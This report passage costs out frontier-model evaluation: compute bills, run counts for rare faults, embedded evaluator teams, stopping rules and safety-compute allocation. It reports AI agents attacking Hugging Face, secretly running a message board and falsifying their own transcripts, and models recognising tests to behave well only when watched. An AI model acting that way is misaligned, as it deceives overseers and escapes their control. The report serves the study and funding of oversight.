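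Planners now reduce the uplift by putting a price on each risk, rather than by scoring how well they have dealt with "design complexity". In the 2026 example, they identify one risk that would add £30 million to the cost and spend £10 million to prevent it. They add the £10 million to the project's cost, raising it from £100 million to £110 million, and subtract the £30 million from the original uplift of £66 million. The remaining £36 million becomes a contingency for problems that nobody has identified.

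HM Treasury has no equivalent percentage for appraisal itself. Its *Green Book* (2026) asks departments to match the effort they put into developing a proposal to the proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. Departments therefore decide how much checking a project deserves, and some will no doubt do too little.

### Announced and estimated percentages

The percentages for aid evaluation, like the genome project's 5 per cent for ethics, began as decisions about priorities. USAID could miss its 3 per cent target, but no evaluation result could show that the right figure was 2 or 4 per cent. New data can show that an estimated percentage is wrong. If a new sample of civil engineering projects overran by 30 per cent on average, an uplift of 66 per cent would be too high, and the Treasury would know roughly what to replace it with.

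The record is mixed on whether estimated percentages change more often than others. UNICEF reconsidered its policy in 2023 and kept the 1 per cent despite years of missing it. USAID's later revisions changed which projects needed an evaluation, partly because auditors had found the earlier requirements unclear. The Treasury still uses its 2002 estimate for non-standard civil engineering, while the Department for Transport, which had many comparable projects and a reason to study them, developed its own approach from data on transport schemes. A percentage calculated from records stays up to date only if someone has the job of collecting new records.

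USAID could have based its percentage on estimated evaluation costs if its units had kept the records that the inspector general wanted. Suppose a unit with a budget of $100 million has to evaluate eight projects. The evaluations would cost $1.6 million, or 1.6 per cent of the budget, at $200,000 each, and about $2.2 million, or 2.2 per cent, at MCC's median price. With these figures from every unit, the agency could have seen where 3 per cent was too much or too little.

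Unlike the Treasury's uplifts, this approach can carry past underspending into the target. A finished bridge's final cost shows how far the estimate was out, but an agency's accounts show only what it spent on evaluation, which may be less than it needed. An average of UNICEF's past spending would produce a target below 1 per cent, which the organisation could meet without doing any more evaluation than before.

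## What does it cost to evaluate one frontier model?

Evaluating one frontier model might cost about $300,000 for a basic outside test, $2.4 million with an embedded team and $14 million for a very thorough programme. These totals combine a few reported costs with many assumed ones, so they are rough. But anyone who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with a figure like USAID's 3 per cent.

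### The compute bill

The cost of running a set of tests is a simple product:

compute cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

Suppose an evaluator runs the model ten times on each of 200 tasks, for a total of 2,000 runs. If each run uses 5 million tokens, the evaluation uses 10 billion. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $100,000, or $50 per run. The price is an average because developers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

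The number of tokens per run can change the cost more than any other term in the formula. On AISI's cyber range, performance was still rising at an allowance of 100 million tokens. A run that used the whole allowance would cost $1,000 at the same price, and 2,000 such runs would cost $2 million. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that, according to some testers, benchmarks for hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build for this reason.

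Evaluators can make the cost predictable by setting a limit in advance. When Epoch AI ran models on mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, it allowed $300 or 72 hours per problem, and all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. However, a model that fails at $300 might have succeeded at $3,000.

Each task is run ten times because a model's answers vary. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by testing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, twice without changing it, with one attempt at each of 200 mathematics problems. The model appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Much of the variation came from servers processing many requests together. In a separate check, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when they sent up to 64 requests at once, and four changed when they sent one at a time. With 128 attempts per problem instead of one, the apparent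 changes nearly disappeared.

The paper is unusual in putting a price on each check that prevented a false conclusion.

| Check | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Repeating the training at least three times with different random starts | $282 |
| Working out beforehand how many problems the comparison needs | $88 |
| Testing an unchanged copy of the model | $27 |
| Making a safety test large enough | $2 |
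| Three re-analyses of existing records | $0 |
| Total | $399 |

The $2 check was good value because it corrected a false result. A safety test that was too small had suggested that one kind of training made the model 10 percentage points less likely to refuse requests. The dollar figures don't apply to frontier models, since Xu and colleagues used a small model and fairly short problems. Repeating the 2,000 agent runs once to check the result would cost another $100,000. But three of the seven checks cost nothing at any scale, because they only need the evaluator to keep good records and reanalyse them.

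### Several versions and little time

An evaluation of one model often covers several versions of it. For its outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. Running the full set of tests on both would double the compute bill to $200,000.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator could also test some of the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that a developer regularly saves during training. Running the full set of tests on ten checkpoints would cost $1 million. A reduced set of 50 tasks with four runs each would cost $10,000 per checkpoint, but it could easily miss a change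 of a few percentage points.

Evaluators can't buy more tests if the developer limits how fast they can use the model. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection and soon reach its limit. The 10 billion tokens in the example would take almost seven days of continuous use at 1 million tokens a minute. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. The same work would take 25 minutes at the 400 million tokens a minute that OpenAI eventually allowed the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, if enough runs could go in parallel.

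### The arithmetic of rare failures

Evaluators can measure a model's average ability with ten runs per task, but they need many more to find a dangerous fault that may occur only once in 1,000 runs.

If the fault occurs with probability *p* on each run, the chance of missing it in every one of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, that number must be 0.05 or less:

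n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the answer is 2,995. A convenient approximation is 3 ÷ *p*, which gives 3,000.

| How often the fault occurs | Runs needed | Cost at $50 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $15 million |

The cost of training the model does not appear in the formula. The $150,000 needed to look for a one-in-1,000 fault is 0.3 per cent of a $50 million training run and 0.003 per cent of a $5 billion one. (A larger model may charge more per token, but the number of runs stays the same.)

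An evaluator who finds no fault in 3,000 runs can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000 (3 ÷ 3,000). For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, a rate just under that would still allow almost 1,000 faults daily. Xu and colleagues make the same point about ability. When their model failed a problem 128 times in a row, they could conclude only that its chance of success was at most 2.3 per cent, which is close to 3 ÷ 128.

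Measuring how often a fault occurs costs much more than seeing it once. An evaluator needs to see the fault roughly 96 times to estimate its rate to within about 20 per cent either way. If the fault occurs in one of every 1,000 runs, that takes about 96,000 runs and costs $4.8 million.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every fault. If the software that checks the runs catches only half of them, the evaluator needs twice as many runs, about 6,000. The calculation further assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which extra runs can't establish. If a model recognises tests, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to, and behaves well in them, 30,000 runs could be as misleading as 3,000.

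Each situation in which the fault might occur needs its own runs, so looking for one-in-1,000 faults in 20 different situations would cost about $3 million. An evaluator can reduce the cost by starting each run just before the point where the fault would appear. A shortened run that used 100,000 tokens would cost $1, so 3,000 of them would cost $3,000. But a short run may miss a fault that develops over a long task, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

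### Staff, comparison groups and expert trials

This estimate assumes that a month of one skilled person's work costs $25,000, or $300,000 a year, including salary, taxes and overheads. Four people working for a month would cost $100,000, as much as the 2,000 runs. They would spend the time adapting tasks to the new model, fixing technical problems, reading what the model did and writing the report.

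Human comparison groups have their own formula:

cost = tasks × people per task × hours per task × hourly pay

Paying three people to attempt each of 50 new tasks costs $120,000 if each attempt takes eight hours and they earn $100 an hour. The evaluator can reuse the results when a new model comes out, so using them for six models would bring the cost to $20,000 per model. But human comparisons become more expensive as models improve, because the evaluator needs longer tasks to find where a model fails. If each attempt took 40 hours, the same comparison would cost $600,000.

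Specialists can often judge a model's answers without a trial. Ten biologists working for ten days at $1,000 a day each would cost $100,000. They could say whether the model's advice was correct, but not whether a beginner could follow it.

A trial can answer that question. Suppose that 20 per cent of beginners complete a laboratory procedure without the model, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model raises this to 40 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

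people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The trial therefore needs 79 people per group, or about 160 in all. If each participant costs $2,000 in pay and $2,500 in supervision and materials, the trial costs $720,000.

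Small effects are expensive to detect. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the trial would need 291 people per group and cost about $2.6 million. Recruiting participants and running the trial also take time, so it is hard to finish in the two weeks or less that evaluators often get before a release.

### Bought material and security

Some tests need material that an evaluator can't make cheaply. A client asked EquiStamp, an AI evaluation company, to build a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell them. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

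Ten flaws would therefore cost between $500,000 and $1 million, or five to ten times the compute bill in the example. An evaluator could use them to test several models, but only until the software's makers fixed them and details became public. One AI company told Canal that he didn't need to buy any because its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model would be looking for weaknesses in systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

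Security is harder to price. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the thieves used the key for three weeks. METR found their use hard to distinguish from its own researchers' work, which suggests that using about $200,000 of tokens a week did not stand out there. The credits were free, so METR did not lose $600,000 in cash, but it had no way to cap the spending. An evaluator that paid for its tokens might have lost a large part of its budget.

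The theft began with a researcher's personal server, where a flaw in an app had silently disabled the login. Preventing this requires separate systems for public and internal work, spending alerts, and someone whose job is to check the alerts. If these measures and a secure room for the most sensitive material cost $1 million a year, an evaluator that tested ten models a year would have to add $100,000 to the budget for each model.

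### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best public record of the resources used in a piece of independent evaluation. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days at its offices, but spent six days there over three visits.

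The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. They asked for more and received about 200, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had secretly set up. The message board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Back at OpenAI on 5 and 6 August, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

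OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected nearly 1,200 transcripts. The investigators analysed these on 15 and 16 August, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and concluded that the records now covered just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

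The investigators did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. This had happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have cost much less but missed the falsified records.

METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 of tokens, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied free. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the full set twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $400,000 would buy 40 billion tokens, four times the total for the 2,000 test runs.

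The three-person team spent 18 person-days on site, and also wrote and revised drafts between visits and until shortly before publication on 26 August. If all three worked full time for those four weeks, their labor came to a little under three person-months, or roughly $75,000 at the assumed rate. The investigation would then have cost about $475,000, more than four fifths of it for tokens.

Even so, the team ran short of staff time before it ran out of tokens. It had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, and did not have time to read much of what several of the twelve searches found. Another $400,000 of tokens would have helped little without more people to check the results.

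The $475,000 also leaves out OpenAI's work. Nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth, other staff compiled the data, and the company reviewed several drafts and decided what to remove. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR has acknowledged that an investigation that also covered causes and remedies could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Three people working for three months would cost $225,000 before token costs.

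### The embedded teams of autumn 2026

Embedded evaluation needs more labour than an investigation lasting a few weeks. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reports that six METR employees have been working at Anthropic since October, with company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave no end date. If all six work full time, they will provide 72 person-months a year, which would cost $1.8 million at the assumed rate.

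Anthropic has defined three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is up to 24 person-months, or $600,000. The team will examine four questions about models trying to undermine the methods developers use to align or control them: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Each question will therefore take an average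 of at most six person-months.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has a smaller task. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Each person who stays the full six weeks will contribute about 1.4 person-months. The two organisations also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to thezvi.

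OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. The "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but most of its work sounds like technical help, so a strict budget for independent evaluation would probably exclude it.

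The terms of access affect how much an evaluator can do in a month. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Until then, Apollo may spend days confirming something that an employee could have explained in an hour.

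It is unclear how much of this work to attribute to a single model. METR's team at Anthropic assesses the company's safety practices as well as its models. If Anthropic released four major models in a year and the team divided its time equally among them, each model would account for 18 person-months, or $450,000. Apollo's questions also cover several models, so attributing all 24 person-months to one of them gives a high estimate.

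### Three budgets for one model

The three budgets share these assumptions. Tokens cost $10 per million and a person-month costs $25,000. An ordinary run uses 5 million tokens, so it costs $50. Using other models to read and check the runs adds 20 per cent to the compute bill for testing.

The low budget pays for a test of the finished model shortly before release, mostly with existing tasks. The middle budget pays for a team the size of Apollo's to work inside the developer for four months. The team tests two versions of the model and checks five situations for faults that occur once in 1,000 tries. The high budget covers runs as long as AISI's longest, a team of six for a year, a laboratory trial, and an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face incident.

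| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 2,000 runs at $50: $100,000 | 2,000 runs on each of two versions: $200,000 | The same 4,000 runs at $1,000: $4,000,000 |
| Tests during training, $10,000 per checkpoint | None | 5 checkpoints: $50,000 | 10 checkpoints: $100,000 |
| Search for rare faults | 1-in-100 fault, one situation: $15,000 | 1-in-1,000 faults, 5 situations: $750,000 | 1-in-1,000 faults, 20 situations: $3,000,000 |
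| Automated checking, 20% of the three items above | $23,000 | $200,000 | $1,420,000 |
| Evaluators' staff | 4 person-months: $100,000 | 24 person-months: $600,000 | 72 person-months: $1,800,000 |
| Human comparison groups | One sixth of an eight-hour comparison: $20,000 | Full eight-hour comparison: $120,000 | Full 40-hour comparison: $600,000 |
| Outside experts or trial | None | 10 experts for 10 days: $100,000 | Trial with 160 people: $720,000 |
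| Undisclosed software flaws | None | 2 at $75,000: $150,000 | 10 at $100,000: $1,000,000 |
| Secure facilities | One tenth of a $250,000 set-up: $25,000 | One tenth of a $1 million set-up: $100,000 | Half of a $1 million set-up: $500,000 |
| Developer's staff time | 1 person-month: $25,000 | 4 person-months: $100,000 | 12 person-months: $300,000 |
| Incident investigation | None | None | $475,000 |
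| **Total** | **$308,000** | **$2,370,000** | **$13,915,000** |

Compute, including automated checking, makes up 45 per cent of the low budget, 51 per cent of the middle one and 61 per cent of the high one. All of it is costed at an assumed list price. If the average price fell to $2 per million tokens, the middle budget would drop to $1.41 million, and staff would become its largest item.

The number of situations searched for rare faults matters almost as much. Each one adds $180,000 to the middle budget, including the checking, so searching 20 situations instead of five would more than double the total. Looking for one-in-10,000 faults instead of one-in-1,000 faults in the original five would add about $8 million.

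Several items would cost less per model if evaluators shared them. The low budget already assumes that one human comparison group will serve six models, and evaluators could also share purchased software flaws or secure facilities. A laboratory trial is harder to share because its result applies only to the model that the participants used.

The three budgets equal 0.06, 0.5 and 2.8 per cent of the cost of the imaginary developer's $500 million final training run. A developer that spent $50 million on its run would face the same evaluation costs, equal to 0.6, 4.7 and 28 per cent of that amount.

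## How much evaluation is enough?

Evaluation is worth paying for until the next dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. The three budgets for one model, from about $300,000 to $14 million, can't show where that point is because they estimate the cost of the work without estimating the value of its results.

### The expected-harm test

The harm that an evaluation prevents, on average, is the product of four terms:

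harm prevented = chance of a serious flaw × chance that the test finds it × chance that the developer acts on the finding × loss

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and testers have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer fixes it or holds the model back in time. Otherwise the flaw causes $10 billion of damage. The evaluation then prevents 1% × 20% × 50% × $10 billion = $10 million of harm on average. (All four figures are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.)

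| Change to the example | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Chance of a flaw 0.1% instead of 1% | $1 million |
| Chance of finding it 60% instead of 20% | $30 million |
| Chance of action 10% instead of 50% | $2 million |
| Loss $100 billion instead of $10 billion | $100 million |
| Training cost $5 billion instead of $500 million | $10 million |

The last row shows no change because the formula does not include training cost. Training cost can still matter indirectly, since an expensive model is often more capable and has more users, which may raise the chance of a flaw or the size of the loss. But it is only a rough guide to risk, because a cheap model distilled from an expensive one could be nearly as dangerous.

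The $10 million is the value of the whole evaluation, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would be better. Raising the budget from $2.4 million to $14 million costs about $11.5 million. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of finding the flaw is worth $500,000, so the larger budget would have to raise that chance from 20 to 43 per cent to cover the extra cost.

Raising the chance that a developer acts on an evaluation's findings from 50 to 100 per cent would double the evaluation's value without any extra tests. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), which is about choosing models for routine work, makes the general point that better measurement has economic value only if it changes a deployment decision that matters enough. Publication may help, because a developer has more reason to act on a finding it knows the public will read. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat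 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A developer making this calculation might count only its own losses. If other people would bear $9 billion of the $10 billion loss, the evaluation is worth $1 million to the developer and $10 million to society, so the developer will probably buy too little. A full calculation would also subtract the cost of false alarms. If testing wrongly delayed one safe model in 100, and each delay cost $100 million, the benefit would fall by about $1 million.

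### How far to search

The next run of a test is worth less than the last one, because an earlier run may already have revealed the flaw. Suppose the flaw shows up once in 1,000 runs, each costing $50 as in the earlier budgets. Certain detection would be worth 1% × 50% × $10 billion, or $50 million. The first run has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing the flaw, so it is worth $50,000. After *n* runs without a result, the value of planning one more, as seen from the start, is:

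$50 million × p × (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the frequency of the flaw. The value falls to $50, the price of a run, after about 6,900 runs. The best budget for this search is therefore about $345,000.

| How often the flaw appears | Loss | Runs worth paying for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 4,600 | $230,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 6,900 | $345,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 9,200 | $460,000 |
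| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 46,000 | $2.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | 230,000 | $11.5 million |

The best budget only doubles if the loss is 100 times as large, but it grows more than thirtyfold if the flaw is 100 times as rare. If the flaw appeared once in a million runs, the first run would be worth exactly its $50 cost, so testing would gain nothing. These results assume that a rare flaw does as much damage as a common one and that the evaluator knows how rare it is. In practice, the evaluator has to choose how rare a flaw to look for, which largely determines the budget.

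Even an enormous loss doesn't justify repeating one search indefinitely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it, provided the spending works. In most of the paper's scenarios, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. These sums cover every way of making AI less dangerous, and evaluation could use only a small part of them. With a loss of $10 trillion, the search for the one-in-1,000 flaw would still cost only $690,000. Money beyond that would do more good if spent on searching for rarer flaws or searching in more situations.

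Research on computer security offers an upper limit on spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains a model in which a company invests until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published the model in 2002, showed that for two broad classes of assumption about how spending prevents breaches, the best investment never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to budgets for controlling AI agents, and adds that an organisation cannot estimate the expected loss without records of what its agents did.

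In the example, the expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the limit would be $37 million. That is well over twice the high budget for one model, so the limit constrains very little. It also assumes that each extra dollar reduces the loss by less than the one before. If a $90 million safeguard removed the whole $100 million loss and nothing cheaper helped at all, it would be worth buying even though it exceeds the limit.

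### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators can also decide how much is enough while they are testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule based on the "missing mass", the total probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. After each result, testers calculate an upper limit on the missing mass, and they stop once that limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. Testers who check repeatedly and stop at the first reassuring result often stop too early. The proposed limit accounts for the repeated checks, so the chance of stopping too early stays under control whenever the testers stop.

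*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar idea to measuring ability. Evaluators stop running tasks once the results are precise enough and spend the compute on results that are still uncertain, such as those near a dangerous threshold. The saving can be large, because a single task in some tests of AI agents costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. Stopping early also gives the developer more time to fix what the evaluators find.

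Both rules require someone to choose a threshold, and one basis for choosing it is the loss each kind of mistake would cause. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the loss from releasing an unsafe model with the loss from delaying a safe one. If the first is 100 times the second, the regulator should approve release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. A regulator who starts with even odds would need at least 915 clean tests for a harm that occurs once in 100 tries, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. At $50 each, those tests would cost about $46,000, $460,000 and $4.6 million.

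The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the starting odds. A regulator who already believed the model had only a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe would reach the 1-to-100 standard after almost no testing. Two people who agree on the costs and the method could therefore want very different budgets if they start from different odds.

Extra runs don't help if a model behaves differently when tested, so *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns against assuming that enough tests can remove the harm. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a flawed model hides its flaw from every test. The best budget for the one-in-1,000 search hardly changes, at $320,000, but no number of runs can now protect $20 million of the $50 million at stake. Protecting that share would take another method, such as examining the model's internal workings.

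### Access, data and compute

Evaluators can improve their chance of finding a flaw by buying more tests or by getting more access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much each helps and whether one can replace the other.

The researchers used small neural networks, called probes, in place of auditors. They trained each probe to do one audit task and varied three resources. Access was how much of the audited model's calculation the probe could see, from the final answer back through the hidden layers, the intermediate stages. Data was the number of queries or recorded replies. Compute was the probe's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

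The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers audited 1,650 small models built for the purpose, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

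In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the switch. The paper measured performance as the probability that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5 regardless of how much data or compute they had. Giving them the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

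The third task used four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to tell lies from honest replies. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 recorded replies and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 on 100 replies and 0.98 on 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 replies.

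An evaluator can buy compute and often data, but only the developer can grant access. An evaluator refused access to a model's internals could still estimate a fairness gap well by paying for more queries. For lie detection, more data made up for part of the missing access, and for Mistral, one of the four models, it could replace the missing layers. No amount of data or compute in the experiment helped a probe catch the dishonest developer from predictions alone. A budget rule that gave evaluators money but no access would leave them unable to catch that kind of dishonesty.

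The exchange rates themselves don't transfer to frontier models. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and the largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, so the compute in these tasks is hardly comparable to the millions of tokens in an agent's run. A probe also can't interview an engineer or think of a new test. Goyal and colleagues point out that other audit methods might do better with the same resources, and that three tasks can't represent all audits.

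The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often made the result worse. This is probably because the probes had learned details specific to one kind of lie. An evaluator that spent its whole budget on known failures could similarly miss unfamiliar ones.

### Gan's model of safety compute

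Gan has modeled how a developer should divide its compute over time. The model covers safety research, not outside testing, but it is a rare attempt to calculate how well a fixed share would work.

The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating computer programming to outperforming the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The rules cannot reduce the services customers would otherwise receive during the period by more than 11.5 per cent, or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

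Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, with diminishing returns. At the starting safety share of 5 per cent, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example through studying models already in use. Doubling the share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

| Rule, with the extra compute taken from customers | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
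|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change during the period | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Customers give up the same total amount of services under the last three rules. The constant share does worst because knowledge gained early protects the rest of the period. Customers also lose less when compute is used for evaluation early, because there is less compute then and the models are weaker.

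Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by setting a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of the thirteen versions of the technology tested, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points. Gan measured this loss against the best constant share, so it leaves out the 6.7 points that the twelve-stage rule gains by changing over time, and it doesn't show that a fixed percentage is the better policy. In the other three versions, safety work also advanced capabilities. A regulator who didn't know this in advance could lose 5.9 points if customers could use all the compute that capability research eventually released.

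Whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research depends partly on how much capability research already uses. In the starting case, it should come from customers if they can use the compute released at the end, but if capability research's share exceeds 64 per cent, it should come from capability research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from capability research. However, that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

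The probabilities are not forecasts, since the 75 per cent starting risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project and Gan assumes how danger rises with capability. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the twelve-stage rule reduces it to about 14 per cent. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that the regulator can see and enforce every allocation, and that the danger ends when the period does. The model has only one developer and uses the 12-month deadline to represent its rivals.

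The case for spending early is stronger for evaluators' capacity than for runs on a particular AI model. Staff training, secure facilities and test methods can improve many later evaluations, much as safety knowledge does in Gan's model. The results of 2,000 runs on one AI model lose most of their value when its successor is released. A funder who accepted Gan's reasoning might therefore build capacity first and pay for runs as each new model comes out.

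### Does the need grow with scale?

Many evaluation costs stay the same when a training run becomes more expensive. A secure room costs no more for a model that took $5 billion to train than for a cheaper one, and evaluators can use the same tests on small and large models. Falling token prices reduce the cost of evaluation, but longer tasks raise it because each run uses more tokens and the human comparisons take longer.

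The table shows how these changes combine for the middle budget of $2.37 million if the cost of the training run rises tenfold. "Longer tasks" means ten times as many tokens per run and human comparisons lasting 40 hours instead of eight. "Cheaper tokens" means a price of $2 per million instead of $10.

| Case | Training run | Evaluation cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original middle budget | $500 million | $2.4 million | 0.47% |
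| Cheaper tokens | $5 billion | $1.4 million | 0.03% |
| Longer tasks | $5 billion | $13.7 million | 0.27% |
| Longer tasks and cheaper tokens | $5 billion | $4.1 million | 0.08% |

The cost of evaluation rises in two of the three cases, but more slowly than the cost of training, so its share of development spend falls in all three. However, more autonomous systems can fail in more ways. With longer tasks and no fall in token prices, searching 20 situations for rare faults instead of five would add $27 million and raise the share to 0.8 per cent. The share could therefore rise or fall, depending on how models work and what people use them for rather than on what they cost to train.

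Tests also stop being useful sooner as models improve. In a call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It mentioned FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which the best models' scores had risen from under 2 per cent to 25 per cent. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, launched a harder tier in July 2025 and declared it saturated in September 2026. If a set of tests costs $2 million to build, it adds $200,000 to the cost of each evaluation when used on ten models, but $500,000 when used on only four.

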